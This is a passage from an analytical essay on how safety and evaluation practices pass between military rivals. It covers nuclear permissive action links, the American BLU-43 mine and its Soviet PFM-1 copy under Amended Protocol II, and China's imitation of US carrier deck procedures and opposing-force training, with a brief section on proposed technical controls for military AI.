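In Ding's Chinese case, American specialists visited China's nuclear weapons establishment nine times in the decade after 1990, and Chinese scientists asked for help with PALs. The Clinton administration refused, fearing that an explanation would reveal too much about American warheads. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the contacts collapsed.

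The memoir *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) complicates this account by describing a much earlier Chinese request. Siegfried Hecker, one of the American participants, ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. He writes that Harold Agnew, a previous director, visited China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in 1982 and brought back a request for PAL technology. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the NPT did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

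The 1982 request supports Ding on one point. PALs had been public knowledge for twenty years by then, so the Chinese specialists already had the idea. They lacked, or thought they lacked, the knowledge to make one work in their own warheads.

Hecker, though, describes contact between the American and Chinese scientists in the 1990s as warm and surprisingly open. When a Los Alamos group toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990, three of its five members had ties to American intelligence, and the hosts knew that these three weren't weapons scientists. On a 1994 visit, Chinese specialists told Hecker that they particularly wanted to work on building safety and security into the weapons themselves, and he recommended this to the Energy Department. The State Department instead confined the programme to nonproliferation and to protecting and accounting for nuclear materials, and a committee from half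 a dozen agencies oversaw it. As the programme moved into these areas, Los Alamos lost touch with the weapons scientists it had got to know.

Contact between the scientists was weak partly because Washington chose to limit it. Officials worried about espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. If these worries determined both how much the scientists could meet and what they could share, then limited contact was less a cause of the refusal than another result of the same policy. Hecker was an enthusiast for the programme and has an interest in blaming the bureaucracy. But Ding's argument depends on the networks having an effect of their own, and in this case that effect is hard to separate from the politics.

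China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report. In 2004 its weapons scientists were ready to resume contact, but the general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. According to Hecker, the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Work on protecting nuclear materials continued with a Chinese civilian institute, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre outside Beijing. Hecker believes that the protection methods reached the military sites too, although he admits that the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

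There is limited evidence on whether China has PALs. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) considers it likely that Chinese weapons have some technical control on their use, developed through China's own work, Russian help, or both, but its only source for this is a 2001 Washington Post article. Russian help is possible but not well supported. Hecker and his colleagues suspected it in a 1994 paper, but only as a possibility. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons science, and Hecker says that a thorough review of open Russian sources found little about safety or security.

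China's older safeguard was to keep warheads and missiles apart. In 1967, long before any American visit, China's top military body put the missile force under its own direct command. According to Cunningham, warheads stay in a central depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province until China's political and military leaders order a higher state of alert. She points out that working locks should have made this separation redundant, yet China kept it even though it makes the force more vulnerable to a surprise attack. Either the leaders have unusual trust in physical separation or their locks aren't reliable enough. In *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists still believed that nearly all Chinese warheads were stored away from their launchers.

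Storing warheads away from missiles is becoming harder for China to sustain. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the stockpile at about 620 warheads and growing. Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports a Pentagon claim that China is making progress towards being able to launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles land, which it couldn't do with its warheads in a distant mountain. Submarines at sea can't use warheads stored in Shaanxi either. Separate storage also depends heavily on the people who run it, and The Washington Times (2026) describes a report which found that the PLA struggled to recruit and keep skilled warhead managers. As China mounts more warheads on missiles, it will depend more on coded locks, and outsiders can't confirm that it has them.

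China made one major safety improvement without American help. In 1994 Hecker's group concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and left safety to careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. They also did not seem to be "one-point safe". A one-point safe warhead produces no significant nuclear yield if its explosive is accidentally detonated at any single point. Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. According to the history by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosive in its last test, in July 1996.

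After nuclear testing stopped, China seems to have copied the American approach to checking ageing warheads, which combines old test data with simulations and new laboratory experiments. American laboratories have published widely on this approach. Hecker thinks that China's weapons laboratory chose to emulate it and rebuilt itself as a modern scientific institution to do so. In his view, Chinese visitors had always cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular secrets, and scientists who had trained in the West brought that knowledge home. This is an example of tacit knowledge passing between rivals without a formal agreement. The safeguard also has an obvious military use, since a country that can't test its weapons wants to know that they will still detonate.

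### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might get hold of one. The United States spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision gear, detection equipment and training for the people who guarded the Pakistani arsenal. It did not supply permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. American lawyers objected, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden kill switch that would let Washington disable their weapons in a war with India.

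This fear was reasonable. A PAL exists to stop a weapon from working, and the recipient of a modern one would have to trust its maker about what else could make it disable the weapon. Pakistani engineers could not have checked the device thoroughly without details that American engineers were unwilling to give, and the Americans could not have fitted it without details of Pakistani warheads. Night-vision goggles raise neither problem. Pakistan says it developed its own coded locks instead, and American officials have generally accepted this, but no outsider has published a test of how well the locks work.

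Ding's example of a complex exchange that succeeded is the one between the United States and Russia. The trust behind it dated from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists visited each other's secret test sites to measure the size of one nuclear explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. Each side had to bring instruments to the other's site and agree on what they could record. Many of the same laboratories worked together after the Soviet collapse. In December 1994 the American and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let their specialists share technical information on keeping warheads safe. One of its projects, TOBOS, dealt with monitoring equipment.

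TOBOS shows that former enemies could work together on sensitive hardware, but monitoring equipment probably reveals less than a lock inside the firing circuit. Ding's case doesn't establish that the United States would have given Russia a Category F PAL. Russia didn't need one, since it already had its own locks.

Russia was also much closer than China to being an equal of the United States. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, against 45 or 46 for China. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn". American engineers reveal less when their counterparts already know most of what they are discussing. This could explain the difference between the Russian and Chinese cases about as well as trust does.

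### Other reasons for sharing or refusing

Ding argues that none of several rival explanations accounts for the whole pattern. The risk of proliferation, for example, was a good reason to refuse Pakistan, because helping a new nuclear state with its weapons might reward it for building them and encourage others to follow. But it does not explain why the United States also refused China, which had been a nuclear power since 1964.

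Domestic politics is a stronger explanation. The Cox report ended the American laboratories' work with China. Ding can reply that Chinese requests had already gone unanswered for years. The refusal in 1982 supports this reply, because relations were fairly good then and nobody was accusing Los Alamos of leaking to Beijing. But Hecker's account of 1994 and 1995 supports the political explanation, because it shows that fear of Chinese spying was limiting what the laboratories could do well before it became a public scandal.

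The law was less of an obstacle than officials suggested. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them. But it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a weapon before 1967, so advising China on locks for its weapons was not obviously illegal under the treaty. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle because it restricts what officials may tell foreigners about warhead design. Even so, the United States found a way to help France, a country it trusted, in the 1970s. French scientists described their work, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice known as "negative guidance".

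The last explanation is based on how the recipient handles its weapons. A government that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has less use for a coded lock than one that gives armed weapons to field commanders. This may help explain why China managed for so long without PALs, but not why Chinese scientists kept asking for them or why the Americans kept refusing.

Despite these objections, Ding's account still explains reasonably well why complex devices are hard to share. Its claim that contact between scientists was the deciding factor is less convincing, because governments decided how much contact to allow in both the Chinese and the Russian cases. Washington allowed far more with Russia because it feared what might happen to Soviet weapons after 1991.

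### A "permissive action link for AI"

American officials have said they want a "permissive action link for AI". They meant a technical control that would keep a military AI system from acting without authorisation or beyond limits set by its commanders, and that the United States could share with a rival because both sides would be safer. The comparison implies that permissive action links provide this kind of control over nuclear weapons and that the United States shared them with a rival.

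The comparison between nuclear locks and safety devices for military AI works best where there is a single point to lock. If an AI program recommends targets and a missile needs a code before it can fire, the code prevents unauthorised firing whatever is wrong with the program. It doesn't help when an authorised weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, because the lock is already open by then. An environmental sensing device, which keeps a warhead inert until it detects the forces of flight, is a closer model for that problem. A drone could similarly disarm itself outside a set area or after a set time. But a missile's flight produces a few measurable forces in a known order, and nobody has a similarly short list of measurements that distinguishes a tank from everything else on a battlefield.

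In 1962, the United States shared the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons. The same approach could work for simple rules about military AI, such as requiring two people to approve an attack or fitting a cut-off that the software can't override. A government can publish such rules without revealing anything about its own systems. Governments can also agree on a principle without sharing technology, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.

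Much of what would make an AI weapon safe resembles the Category F lock instead. To show a rival how to test a target-recognition system properly, engineers would have to discuss what data they trained it on, which sensors feed it and when it fails. An enemy could use that list of failures to fool the system. If the engineers supplied their testing software, the recipient would worry, as Pakistan did, about a kill switch. The worry would probably be greater, because hostile code is easier to hide than a hostile circuit. The better precedents for this kind of safeguard are the exchange with China in the 1990s, which never got as far as the weapons, and the exchange with Russia, which followed years of joint work.

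### Borrowed or home-made

The record contains no clear case of a rival copying a working American PAL. The Soviet Union had effective locks by the end of the Cold War, but it also had its own custody system, a scare during the Cuban missile crisis and a long-standing distrust of its officers. Its locks are best classed as developed independently, though there is a real chance that the idea of a coded switch came from American publicity. Pakistan's locks belong in the same category if the country's account is true, although its engineers certainly knew that American PALs existed.

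China independently chose to store warheads apart from their delivery systems, and it apparently developed safer explosives independently too. Its permissive action links (PALs) can't be classed as copied or independent without better evidence that they exist. China's programme for checking warheads without nuclear tests is the strongest candidate for a working copy of a foreign safeguard, but the evidence comes from outsiders who lost access to the laboratories in 1999.

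## An American mine and its Soviet copy

An enemy can collect and study landmines that an air force scatters by the thousand, but is unlikely to get hold of an American nuclear lock that way. During the Vietnam War the United States dropped a small plastic mine, the BLU-43, on trails in Laos, and the Soviet Union later built a close copy called the PFM-1. The American mine contained a chemical device to make it harmless after a time, but the first Soviet version had no such device.

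The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty that restricts mines and booby-traps, defines such devices by how they work. A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. Self-deactivation also leaves the mine in place, and happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently.

### The Dragontooth

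The BLU-43, nicknamed Dragontooth, was part of an American effort to stop North Vietnamese troops from infiltrating the South. It was about 75 mm long and shaped like a maple seed, so it spun as it fell and needed no parachute. One dispenser under an aircraft held 4,800 of them. Each had 9 grams of explosive, which could take off a foot but might not flatten a lorry's tyre.

*BLU-43 B or BLU-44 A/B "Dragontooth"*, a post on a British collectors' forum about a cutaway model, gives the most detailed public description of the American mine's insides. The mine held two liquids separated by a spring-loaded piston. After the mine left its container, the piston moved and the liquids mixed to form the explosive. A footstep on the plastic body then squeezed the liquid, and the pressure released the firing pin.

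Once mixed, the liquids also began slowly dissolving the cover of a small capsule inside the mine. When the cover was weak enough, a spring pushed a tablet through it into the explosive, and the tablet neutralised the explosive.

A related model, the BLU-44A/B, had a more elaborate system, in which a capsule produced hydrogen gas that was supposed to build up enough pressure to set off the fuze. If that failed, the gas would burst the case or force the contents out through a small hole, and a second chemical would neutralise any remaining explosive. The post gives this model a nominal life of 84 hours but says it destroyed itself after 14 to 35 days, and does not explain the difference.

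Little is known about how often any of this worked. The United States used the mines mostly in secret, had stopped making them by 1970 and expected to run out by the end of 1971. Even the BLU-43's weight is uncertain, with published figures of 20 and 90 grams.

The tablet also left the detonator live, and a self-neutralised mine looks the same as a working one. A critic of American mine policy told Meduza (2024), a Russian news outlet in exile, that deminers have to treat a self-neutralised mine as live, so clearing it costs just as much. The Soviet Union was therefore copying a weapon whose safeguard was already fairly weak.

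### What the Soviet version kept

Outsiders first confirmed that the Soviet army had the PFM-1 shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Bulletpicker's *Russian Landmine, APERS, PFM-1 Birdmine*, a reference page based on ordnance guides for Afghanistan and Ukraine, calls it a "reverse-engineered copy" of the BLU-43. Fenix Insight's *PFM-1*, an entry in a commercial weapons database, says only that specialists think it is a copy of the BLU-43.

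Without Soviet design papers, the case for copying rests mostly on resemblance, but the resemblance is very specific. Both mines have a winged plastic case full of liquid explosive, and the liquid carries the pressure of a footstep to the fuze. Two teams would be unlikely to arrive at this design independently, because small mines don't have to look or work this way. The gravel mine, another American mine of the same war, was a small fabric packet.

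The copy was larger, about 120 mm across, and held 37 grams of explosive, roughly four times as much as the original. It also used a different explosive, a liquid called VS-6D. In *Destruction Methodology for the PFM 1 Series APM*, a presentation for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, Wilkinson describes this liquid as corrosive and toxic and warns that it might cause mines to detonate spontaneously in storage.

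Russia's *Situation with regard to Compliance with the Norms and Principles* (2024), submitted to a treaty meeting in Geneva, confirms that the basic model, the PFM-1, has "no self-destruct and self-deactivation features". Russia was accusing Ukraine of using these mines at the time, so it had a motive to make them sound bad, but the specialist sources agree that the PFM-1 does not self-destruct.

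Soviet designers did consider their own side's safety. According to Wilkinson, the PFM-1's detonator moves into line with the rest of the explosive chain only after the mine has left its dispenser. The American mine protected its handlers by keeping the two liquids apart until release. As the realist account of copying predicts, the PFM-1 had a safeguard for the crews who loaded it but none for a farmer who walked past it a month later.

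Soviet forces scattered the mine widely over Afghan trails and supply routes. Hardly anyone had noticed the American original, but reports that children were picking up the Soviet copy, thinking it was a toy, caused an outcry that contributed to the later campaign to ban landmines.

### Why the device disappeared

Chemistry may explain why the Soviets did not copy the American capsule. In the BLU-43, the liquids mixed only after release, which started the countdown. The PFM-1 apparently left the factory with its explosive ready-made, so release would not have started a countdown, and a cover that dissolved in the explosive would have dissolved in storage. The American tablet was also meant for a different explosive. But chemistry doesn't explain why the PFM-1 had no such device at all, because the Soviets later fitted one to the same body.

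Cost is another possibility. Fenix Insight describes the PFM-1 as an "improved (simplified)" version of the American mine, and leaving out parts saves money on a weapon made by the million. Ukraine alone reported a stockpile of six million in 1999.

The Soviet army may also have wanted its mines to last. A mine that never expires closes a mountain trail for longer, and Soviet troops had little need to walk those trails. This explanation fits Afghanistan well, but the army probably did not design the PFM-1 for Afghanistan. The first ones used there were green because existing stocks were camouflaged for Europe. Soviet plans for a European war relied on rapid advances, and an advancing army has good reason to want its own mines to expire before it reaches them.

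GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that some American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use mines on ground that their own side might have to cross. One reason was that mines and other scattered munitions had failed more often than expected.

Finally, the engineers may have missed the device. In a mine that had lain in Laos for long enough, the cover would have dissolved and the tablet would have gone into the explosive, leaving little more than a cup and a spring. An engineer who opened it might not have guessed what they were for. In an unused mine, the whole system would still have been in place. Nobody has established which kind the Soviets had, or how many.

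The record does not settle the question. The most plausible guess is that the American capsule would not work with the new explosive and that nobody thought a replacement was worth the effort. This is an inference from the hardware, and a Soviet design report could easily prove it wrong.

### The PFM-1S

The Soviets later produced the PFM-1S, a version with a self-destruct device. The only known difference from the PFM-1 is the fuze, according to Fenix Insight's *PFM-1S*. Bulletpicker lists a nominal self-destruct rate of 85% within 40 hours. The delay ranges from one to 40 hours, depending on the temperature.

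The mine seems to perform worse in practice. Human Rights Watch (2022) photographed an exploded PFM-1S near Izium, in eastern Ukraine, and reported that the mechanism "often fails", which leaves mines dangerous for years. OSMP (2024), an online archive of munitions photographs, includes a specialist's note that the mines may stay active far longer than 40 hours and are known to go off at random for weeks. None of these sources gives a measured failure rate, so it's unclear how far the mine falls short of 85%.

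A mine that self-destructs late is also dangerous. Deminers can hardly tell a PFM-1S from a PFM-1 by looking at it, so they have to allow for the chance that it will explode without being touched. UNITED24 Media (2025) reported that officials in the Ukrainian city of Kherson gave residents a similar warning in November 2025.

The way the Soviet army packed the mines suggests that it didn't regard self-destruction mainly as a protection for civilians. It had one canister for the PFM-1, another for the self-destructing PFM-1S, and a third that held 36 of each. Anyone who fired the mixed canister chose to leave half the mines in place indefinitely. The self-destruct fuze let a commander decide how long a minefield should last, which is useful for an army that wants to use the ground later.

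### The limits in Amended Protocol II

The 1996 protocol bans scatterable antipersonnel mines that do not meet its standards. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an aircraft drops 1,000 mines and all of them arm. At least 900 must destroy themselves by day 30, leaving up to 100, some of which might already be dead. By day 120 no more than one may still work, so if all 100 were live on day 30, the back-up would have to disable at least 99 of them.

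| Time after landing | What the protocol requires for 1,000 mines | PFM-1S, nominal performance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | No requirement | 850 destroyed, 150 left |
| 30 days | At least 900 destroyed | Not stated |
| 120 days | No more than 1 still working | Not stated |

The 85% figure for the PFM-1S covers less than two days, and the protocol allows 30 days to reach 90%. If another 50 of the 150 remaining mines blew up over the next four weeks, the PFM-1S would meet this first limit. The second limit is a much bigger problem. Fenix Insight and OSMP both describe the fuze as the only difference from the PFM-1, and neither mentions a back-up that would deactivate the mine if the fuze failed. Without one, the PFM-1S breaks the protocol's design rule even if most of the fuzes work.

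Claims about reliability, including American ones, also need checking in the field. The Pentagon told GAO that its newer self-destructing mines worked 99.99% of the time. American forces used about 118,000 of them in the Gulf War, so at that rate about 12 should have failed. An army contractor who cleared part of the battlefield in Kuwait found a very large number of dud American mines and cluster munitions. The Pentagon called the contractor's report inaccurate, but GAO noted that the Pentagon had offered no data to contradict the main finding. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but no inspections, so each government largely judges its own mines.

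### Did Russia meet the limits?

Russia accepted the protocol in March 2005, according to *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government database Verdragenbank. Like China and Ukraine, it used an option to delay the self-destruct rules for older mines by up to nine years. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Russian Federation Mine Ban Policy* puts the end of the delay at 3 December 2007, nine years after the protocol came into force. Counting from the date it took effect for Russia would give September 2014. Both dates have passed. The delay never covered the plain PFM-1, because scatterable mines still had to meet either the self-destruct or the self-deactivation standard during that period.

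Russia says it complies fully. It has destroyed a lot of old stock, including more than 464,000 antipersonnel mines in 2010 that did not meet international requirements. Some of its newer scatterable mines, such as the POM-3, can self-destruct. But the size of its remaining PFM stockpile is unknown.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of scattering PFM mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Russian Federation Cluster Munition Ban Policy* reviewed about 30 of the early claims and could not determine who was responsible. It also noted that most of Ukraine's remaining antipersonnel mines were PFM-1S mines, which have a self-destruct device. This is inconsistent with Russia's complaint that the mines it found had none.

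More recent evidence of Russian use includes a picture posted in March 2025 by a Telegram channel linked to the Russian military, with a caption joking about people losing their legs. Human Rights Watch's *four PFM antipersonnel landmines attached to the underside of a DJI drone* (2025) reproduces the picture. The Kherson officials also blamed Russian drones for the mines in their city. A photograph can't show which fuze is inside a mine, but this makes little legal difference. The PFM-1 clearly fails the standard, and the PFM-1S appears to lack the required back-up. If Russian forces are using either one, Russia is not meeting limits it has accepted.

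The American neutralising device is best classed as removed, because both the BLU-43 and the BLU-44 had one and the first Soviet copy did not. If Soviet engineers saw only mines with spent capsules, "left out" would be more accurate. The self-destruct fuze of the PFM-1S seems to have been developed independently, since it has little in common with the American capsule. It dates from the Soviet period, so the 1996 limits can't have prompted it, although a weaker 1980 protocol may have contributed. A safeguard lost in copying can therefore return in a later redesign, and a treaty can specify how well it has to work without anyone revealing a design. Both remedies have only partly worked for the PFM series.

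## American flight-deck procedures and opposing-force training in China

China's armed forces have imitated two American practices whose whole purpose is safety or evaluation: the procedures that keep people alive on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, and mock battles against a resident opposing force that is free to win. In contrast, the Soviet army could copy an American mine without its neutralising capsule and still have a mine. Neither Chinese case involved a secret practice, and the Pentagon has let Chinese officers visit a carrier and the main training base.

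### Safety on an American carrier

A flight deck packs running jet engines, fuel, bombs and hundreds of people into a small space where it is too loud to hear anyone speak. The US Navy therefore gives each job a colour. According to 99% Invisible, a design website, the deck crew wear these colours on their jerseys, float coats and helmets. Sailors in purple handle fuel, those in red handle weapons and fight fires, those in yellow direct moving aircraft, and those in green work the catapults and arresting wires. The colours let a supervisor see at a glance when someone is in a place where their job doesn't require them to be.

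Flight-deck crews use hand signals instead of speech. Before a launch, each team checks its part of the aircraft or the catapult and signals that it is ready, and anyone who sees a problem can signal a halt. The launch officer, known as the "shooter", crouches and points down the deck to signal the launch only after every team has signaled that it is ready.

Landing is harder, because the pilot has to catch one of several steel cables with a hook under the aircraft's tail. Lights beside the landing area show the pilot whether the approach is too high or too low. A landing signal officer, who is also a carrier pilot, watches from a platform near the stern and gives corrections by radio. The pilot must obey if this officer orders them to break off and go round again. The officer also grades the landing afterwards, so the job combines human control with a form of evaluation.

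The Navy has written much of this down in its Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization manuals, which Parker and Naradichiantama, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, compare with Chinese practice. It gained this knowledge through the loss of aircraft and crews. Andrew Erickson and Gabe Collins recall in *China's Aircraft Carrier* (gCaptain, 2012) that the Navy lost planes and pilots at an extreme rate in wartime, and that losses stayed high well into the early Cold War.

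### What China copied, what it bought and what it had to learn

China's first carrier, the Liaoning, began as a Soviet ship that China acquired unfinished from Ukraine in 1998 and commissioned in September 2012. According to Republic World (2025), an Indian news site, China reverse-engineered the carrier's fighter, the J-15, from a Soviet prototype it got from Ukraine in 2001.

Ukraine also had NITKA, a site in Crimea with a ski-jump ramp and arresting gear on dry land, where Soviet pilots practised before they went to sea. Taipei Times (2011) called it essential for any navy with a Soviet-designed ski-jump carrier. A Chinese naval delegation went there in October 2006, and engineers, pilots and technical experts then visited often, a source in Ukraine's arms industry told SpaceDaily. China later started building its own training complex, the Russian International Affairs Council reports.

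China's deck procedures came largely from the United States. When Chinese television showed the first J-15 landings in November 2012, American naval aviators told Erickson and Collins that they recognised procedures like those in their own manuals. The landing signal officers' platform, the landing lights and the coloured uniforms all looked familiar. Li Jie, a Chinese naval expert, later said that China had copied many parts of the American system to make the Liaoning work, including the coloured uniforms and the gestures, according to a summary in CCAS's *China-PLA Navy (PLAN)*.

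Without Li's statement, the resemblance would be harder to interpret, because Erickson and Collins found that the uniforms and equipment also looked like Russian ones. China could have copied Russia's copy of American practice. But some of the shared details are arbitrary. The launch crew on China's second carrier, the Shandong, wear green sweaters, though launching aircraft doesn't require green clothing. The shooter's gesture is stronger evidence of American influence. On an American carrier it is the signal to fire the catapult, but the Liaoning has no catapult, and its jets take off up a ramp under their own power once the crew release the wheels. The crew needed a signal for that moment, but it didn't have to be the American one. The pose became so popular in China that people photographed themselves doing it in many different places.

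Official visits probably explain only a little of the copying. Most of the detail more likely came from film, photographs and published manuals. Liu Huaqing, who later commanded the Chinese navy, toured the American carrier Kitty Hawk in 1980, and Wu Shengli, then the navy's commander, toured the Harry S. Truman in 2007. An admiral could see the coloured jerseys on a short tour, but could hardly learn a whole system of deck procedures. The visits of 2014 came too late to help with the first landings, since Chinese pilots had by then been landing on the Liaoning for well over a year. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel toured the Liaoning that April, and *Hagel Visits Chinese Aircraft Carrier Liaoning* (Pellerin, 2014) reported that its officers told his party they could still learn much from the Americans. That June the US Navy flew four members of the PLA out to the carrier George Washington,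 according to USC's *Exchange Database*.

American prosecutors have charged Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot, with training Chinese military pilots without authorisation, including in how to take off from and land on a carrier, according to the Justice Department's *Former US Air Force Pilot Arrested*. Duggan denies the allegations and told Australian television that the training involved no secrets and was all in the public domain, CNN reported. In April 2026 an Australian judge rejected his appeal against extradition but did not rule on whether the allegations were true, according to AP. If they are true, the Chinese navy wanted an instructor who could watch its pilots and correct them, which a manual can't do.

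China had to work out much of the rest alone. Its carrier aviation unit started in 2013 with no instructors, training materials or experience, according to *China's Aircraft Carrier Fujian* (Aita, 2025), a paper from Japan's defence research institute. The unit's first recruits were veterans with more than 1,000 flying hours. Even so, several J-15s crashed within a short period in 2016, and critics blamed the flight-control system and poor quality assurance. One pilot, Zhang Chao, died that April when the controls failed during a mock deck landing ashore, according to a Chinese radio report reposted by Brumby, a member of an online defence forum. No deck procedure could have prevented that failure. China had copied the aircraft too, and it discovered some of the faults only by flying, as the Gillis would expect.

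Learning to fly at night also took years. Parker and Naradichiantama cite reports in PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, of difficulties with night training in 2015 and with night take-offs and landings in 2017. The first night-time aerial refuelling came only in 2020. Around then, the navy began training carrier pilots from about the age of 20, some with less than 100 hours on modern fighters. Aita expects these novices to fly mainly by day and in clear weather for now.

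Because China's newest carrier, the Fujian, has electromagnetic catapults, its crew have to adjust the launch force to each aircraft's weight, which depends on its weapons and fuel, and adjust the arresting gear for its return. They can't learn how to do this by watching videos. The US Navy spent years collecting the necessary data for its own aircraft, and Aita thinks China will have to do the same.

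The deck procedures seem to work. A member of the Shandong's crew told China Daily (2025) that launch crews rehearse at the pilots' base ashore before each voyage, and that the two groups go over procedures together at sea. But a state newspaper is unlikely to print anything less flattering. A low accident count would not prove that the procedures work either, because a navy can avoid accidents by flying rarely and in good weather. Erickson and Collins worried in 2012 that public pride in the Liaoning would push commanders to do this. But in 2025 the Liaoning and the Shandong flew about 1,680 sorties over 58 days in the Western Pacific, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *China's Carriers Increasingly Venture Beyond the First Island Chain* (2026), which summarises an American think tank's figures. The two ships could hardly have kept up that rate, about 29 flights a day, without following their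 safety routines in practice.

### The National Training Center

The US Army set up its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave desert, in the early 1980s. Units come for a few weeks to fight a mock enemy that is based there, knows the ground and practises a foreign army's methods all year. During the Cold War, this opposing force played a Soviet regiment. The War Zone's *China's Largest Base Has Replicas Of Taiwan's Presidential Building, Eiffel Tower* compares Fort Irwin with the Chinese base and notes that the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment is the opposing force today.

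The Army's Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) makes it possible to determine who won a mock battle. Each weapon emits a laser pulse when it fires a blank, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. Other instruments record where everyone was, so a commander who believes his tanks reached the ridge in time may see from the plot that they were still in the valley.

After each battle, trained observers lead the commander and his subordinates through a review of what they had planned, what happened and why. Juniors can point out their seniors' mistakes. Visiting units usually lose, and the Army treats losing as normal, so officers have less reason to hide what went wrong. That tolerance is the hardest part to copy, because foreign visitors can observe the lasers and the terrain more easily than officers' confidence that a bad week at Fort Irwin won't end their careers.

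A PLA delegation visited the base in May 2011 (Casem, 2011, *Chinese PLA delegation visits NTC*). The Washington Times (2011) reported that Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman, had objected beforehand that the visitors would gain valuable knowledge of war-fighting. By the time of the visit, the PLA had already begun turning an old target range in Inner Mongolia into a similar centre. It may also have learned from South Korea. StrategyPage's *Chinese Generals Get Really Real* (2015), which is not the most reliable source, says that Chinese observers had watched South Korea's elite opposing force up close and were impressed.

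### The blue force at Zhurihe

The range was Zhurihe, which Chinese armoured troops had used since 1957 and which became a combined-arms training centre in 2007. The enemy is traditionally red in American exercises but blue in the PLA's, because the PLA descends from the Red Army.

China had used opposing forces since 1975. Li (2015) explains in *The Wolves of Zhurihe* that these were ordinary units taking short turns as the enemy, and that their job was to delay the visiting units and then lose. They were still imitating Soviet formations in the 2000s. Their officers also had a career reason not to win, because a general whose brigade lost might take offence and, in an army that runs on patronage, could do the winner serious harm.

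In January 2014 China's army made the 195th Brigade its first full-time opposing force. Between late May and late July, in an exercise called Stride 2014, the 195th fought brigades from six of the country's seven military regions. It beat five of them, and Li records the sixth brigade's result as "Win/Draw". Most visiting units lost 30 to 50 percent of their strength before making contact with the 195th. Many had some of the PLA's newest tanks, while the 195th drove Type 59s, a design from the 1950s. In the one battle the visitors didn't lose, a captain led an improvised battalion because the umpires had ruled all his superiors dead.

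The American influence is clear. The blue force used lasers similar to those in the American MILES system, and the next year every soldier and vehicle carried a location transponder, according to Popular Science's *Stride 2015*. The brigade's structure resembles an American brigade's. In *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Elsa Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin conclude that emulating foreign militaries, above all the American one, has significantly shaped China's blue forces.

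China also tried to copy the American practice of letting units lose exercises, though by different means. Xi Jinping approved the exercise, the army forbade recriminations against the 195th, and the military press reported the defeats almost gleefully. The opposing force at Zhurihe relied on Xi for the protection that an American opposing force gets from decades of custom.

The scores are an imprecise measure of the visiting brigades' ability, because the organisers gave the blue force control of the air and superior artillery, denied the visitors advanced reconnaissance, and subjected them to simulated nuclear, biological and chemical attack. Almost any brigade would have struggled under those conditions. A test that nearly every unit fails can shake an army out of complacency, but it is a poor way to tell which units are ready. For 2015 the planners split each battle into three rounds,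 possibly to give visitors a chance to correct their mistakes.

### Formalism

Chinese officers use the word "formalism" for going through the motions to satisfy superiors. The 195th's first commander, Xia Minglong, said earlier training had been "overly formal, with little achieved". According to Zee News' *China's 'peace disease'*, PLA Daily has also warned that a "peace disease" had spread throughout the armed forces.

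The complaints continued after the 2014 reforms. CLAWS (2026), an Indian army think tank, cites a 2023 PLA Daily article reporting that when reports pile up at the end of the year, units copy the previous year's summary, list the same generic problems and attach the same vague plans for solving them. This is an almost pure case of decoupling, because units complete the review and produce a document but change nothing.

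A different complaint, translated in Asia Society's *PLA Watch #24* (2026), is that some in the PLA care more about evaluation than about practical use. New subjects take a long time to show results, and those results are hard to quantify, so units leave the subjects out of the daily training plan. More evaluation would not fix this, because the units already train to do well on evaluations.

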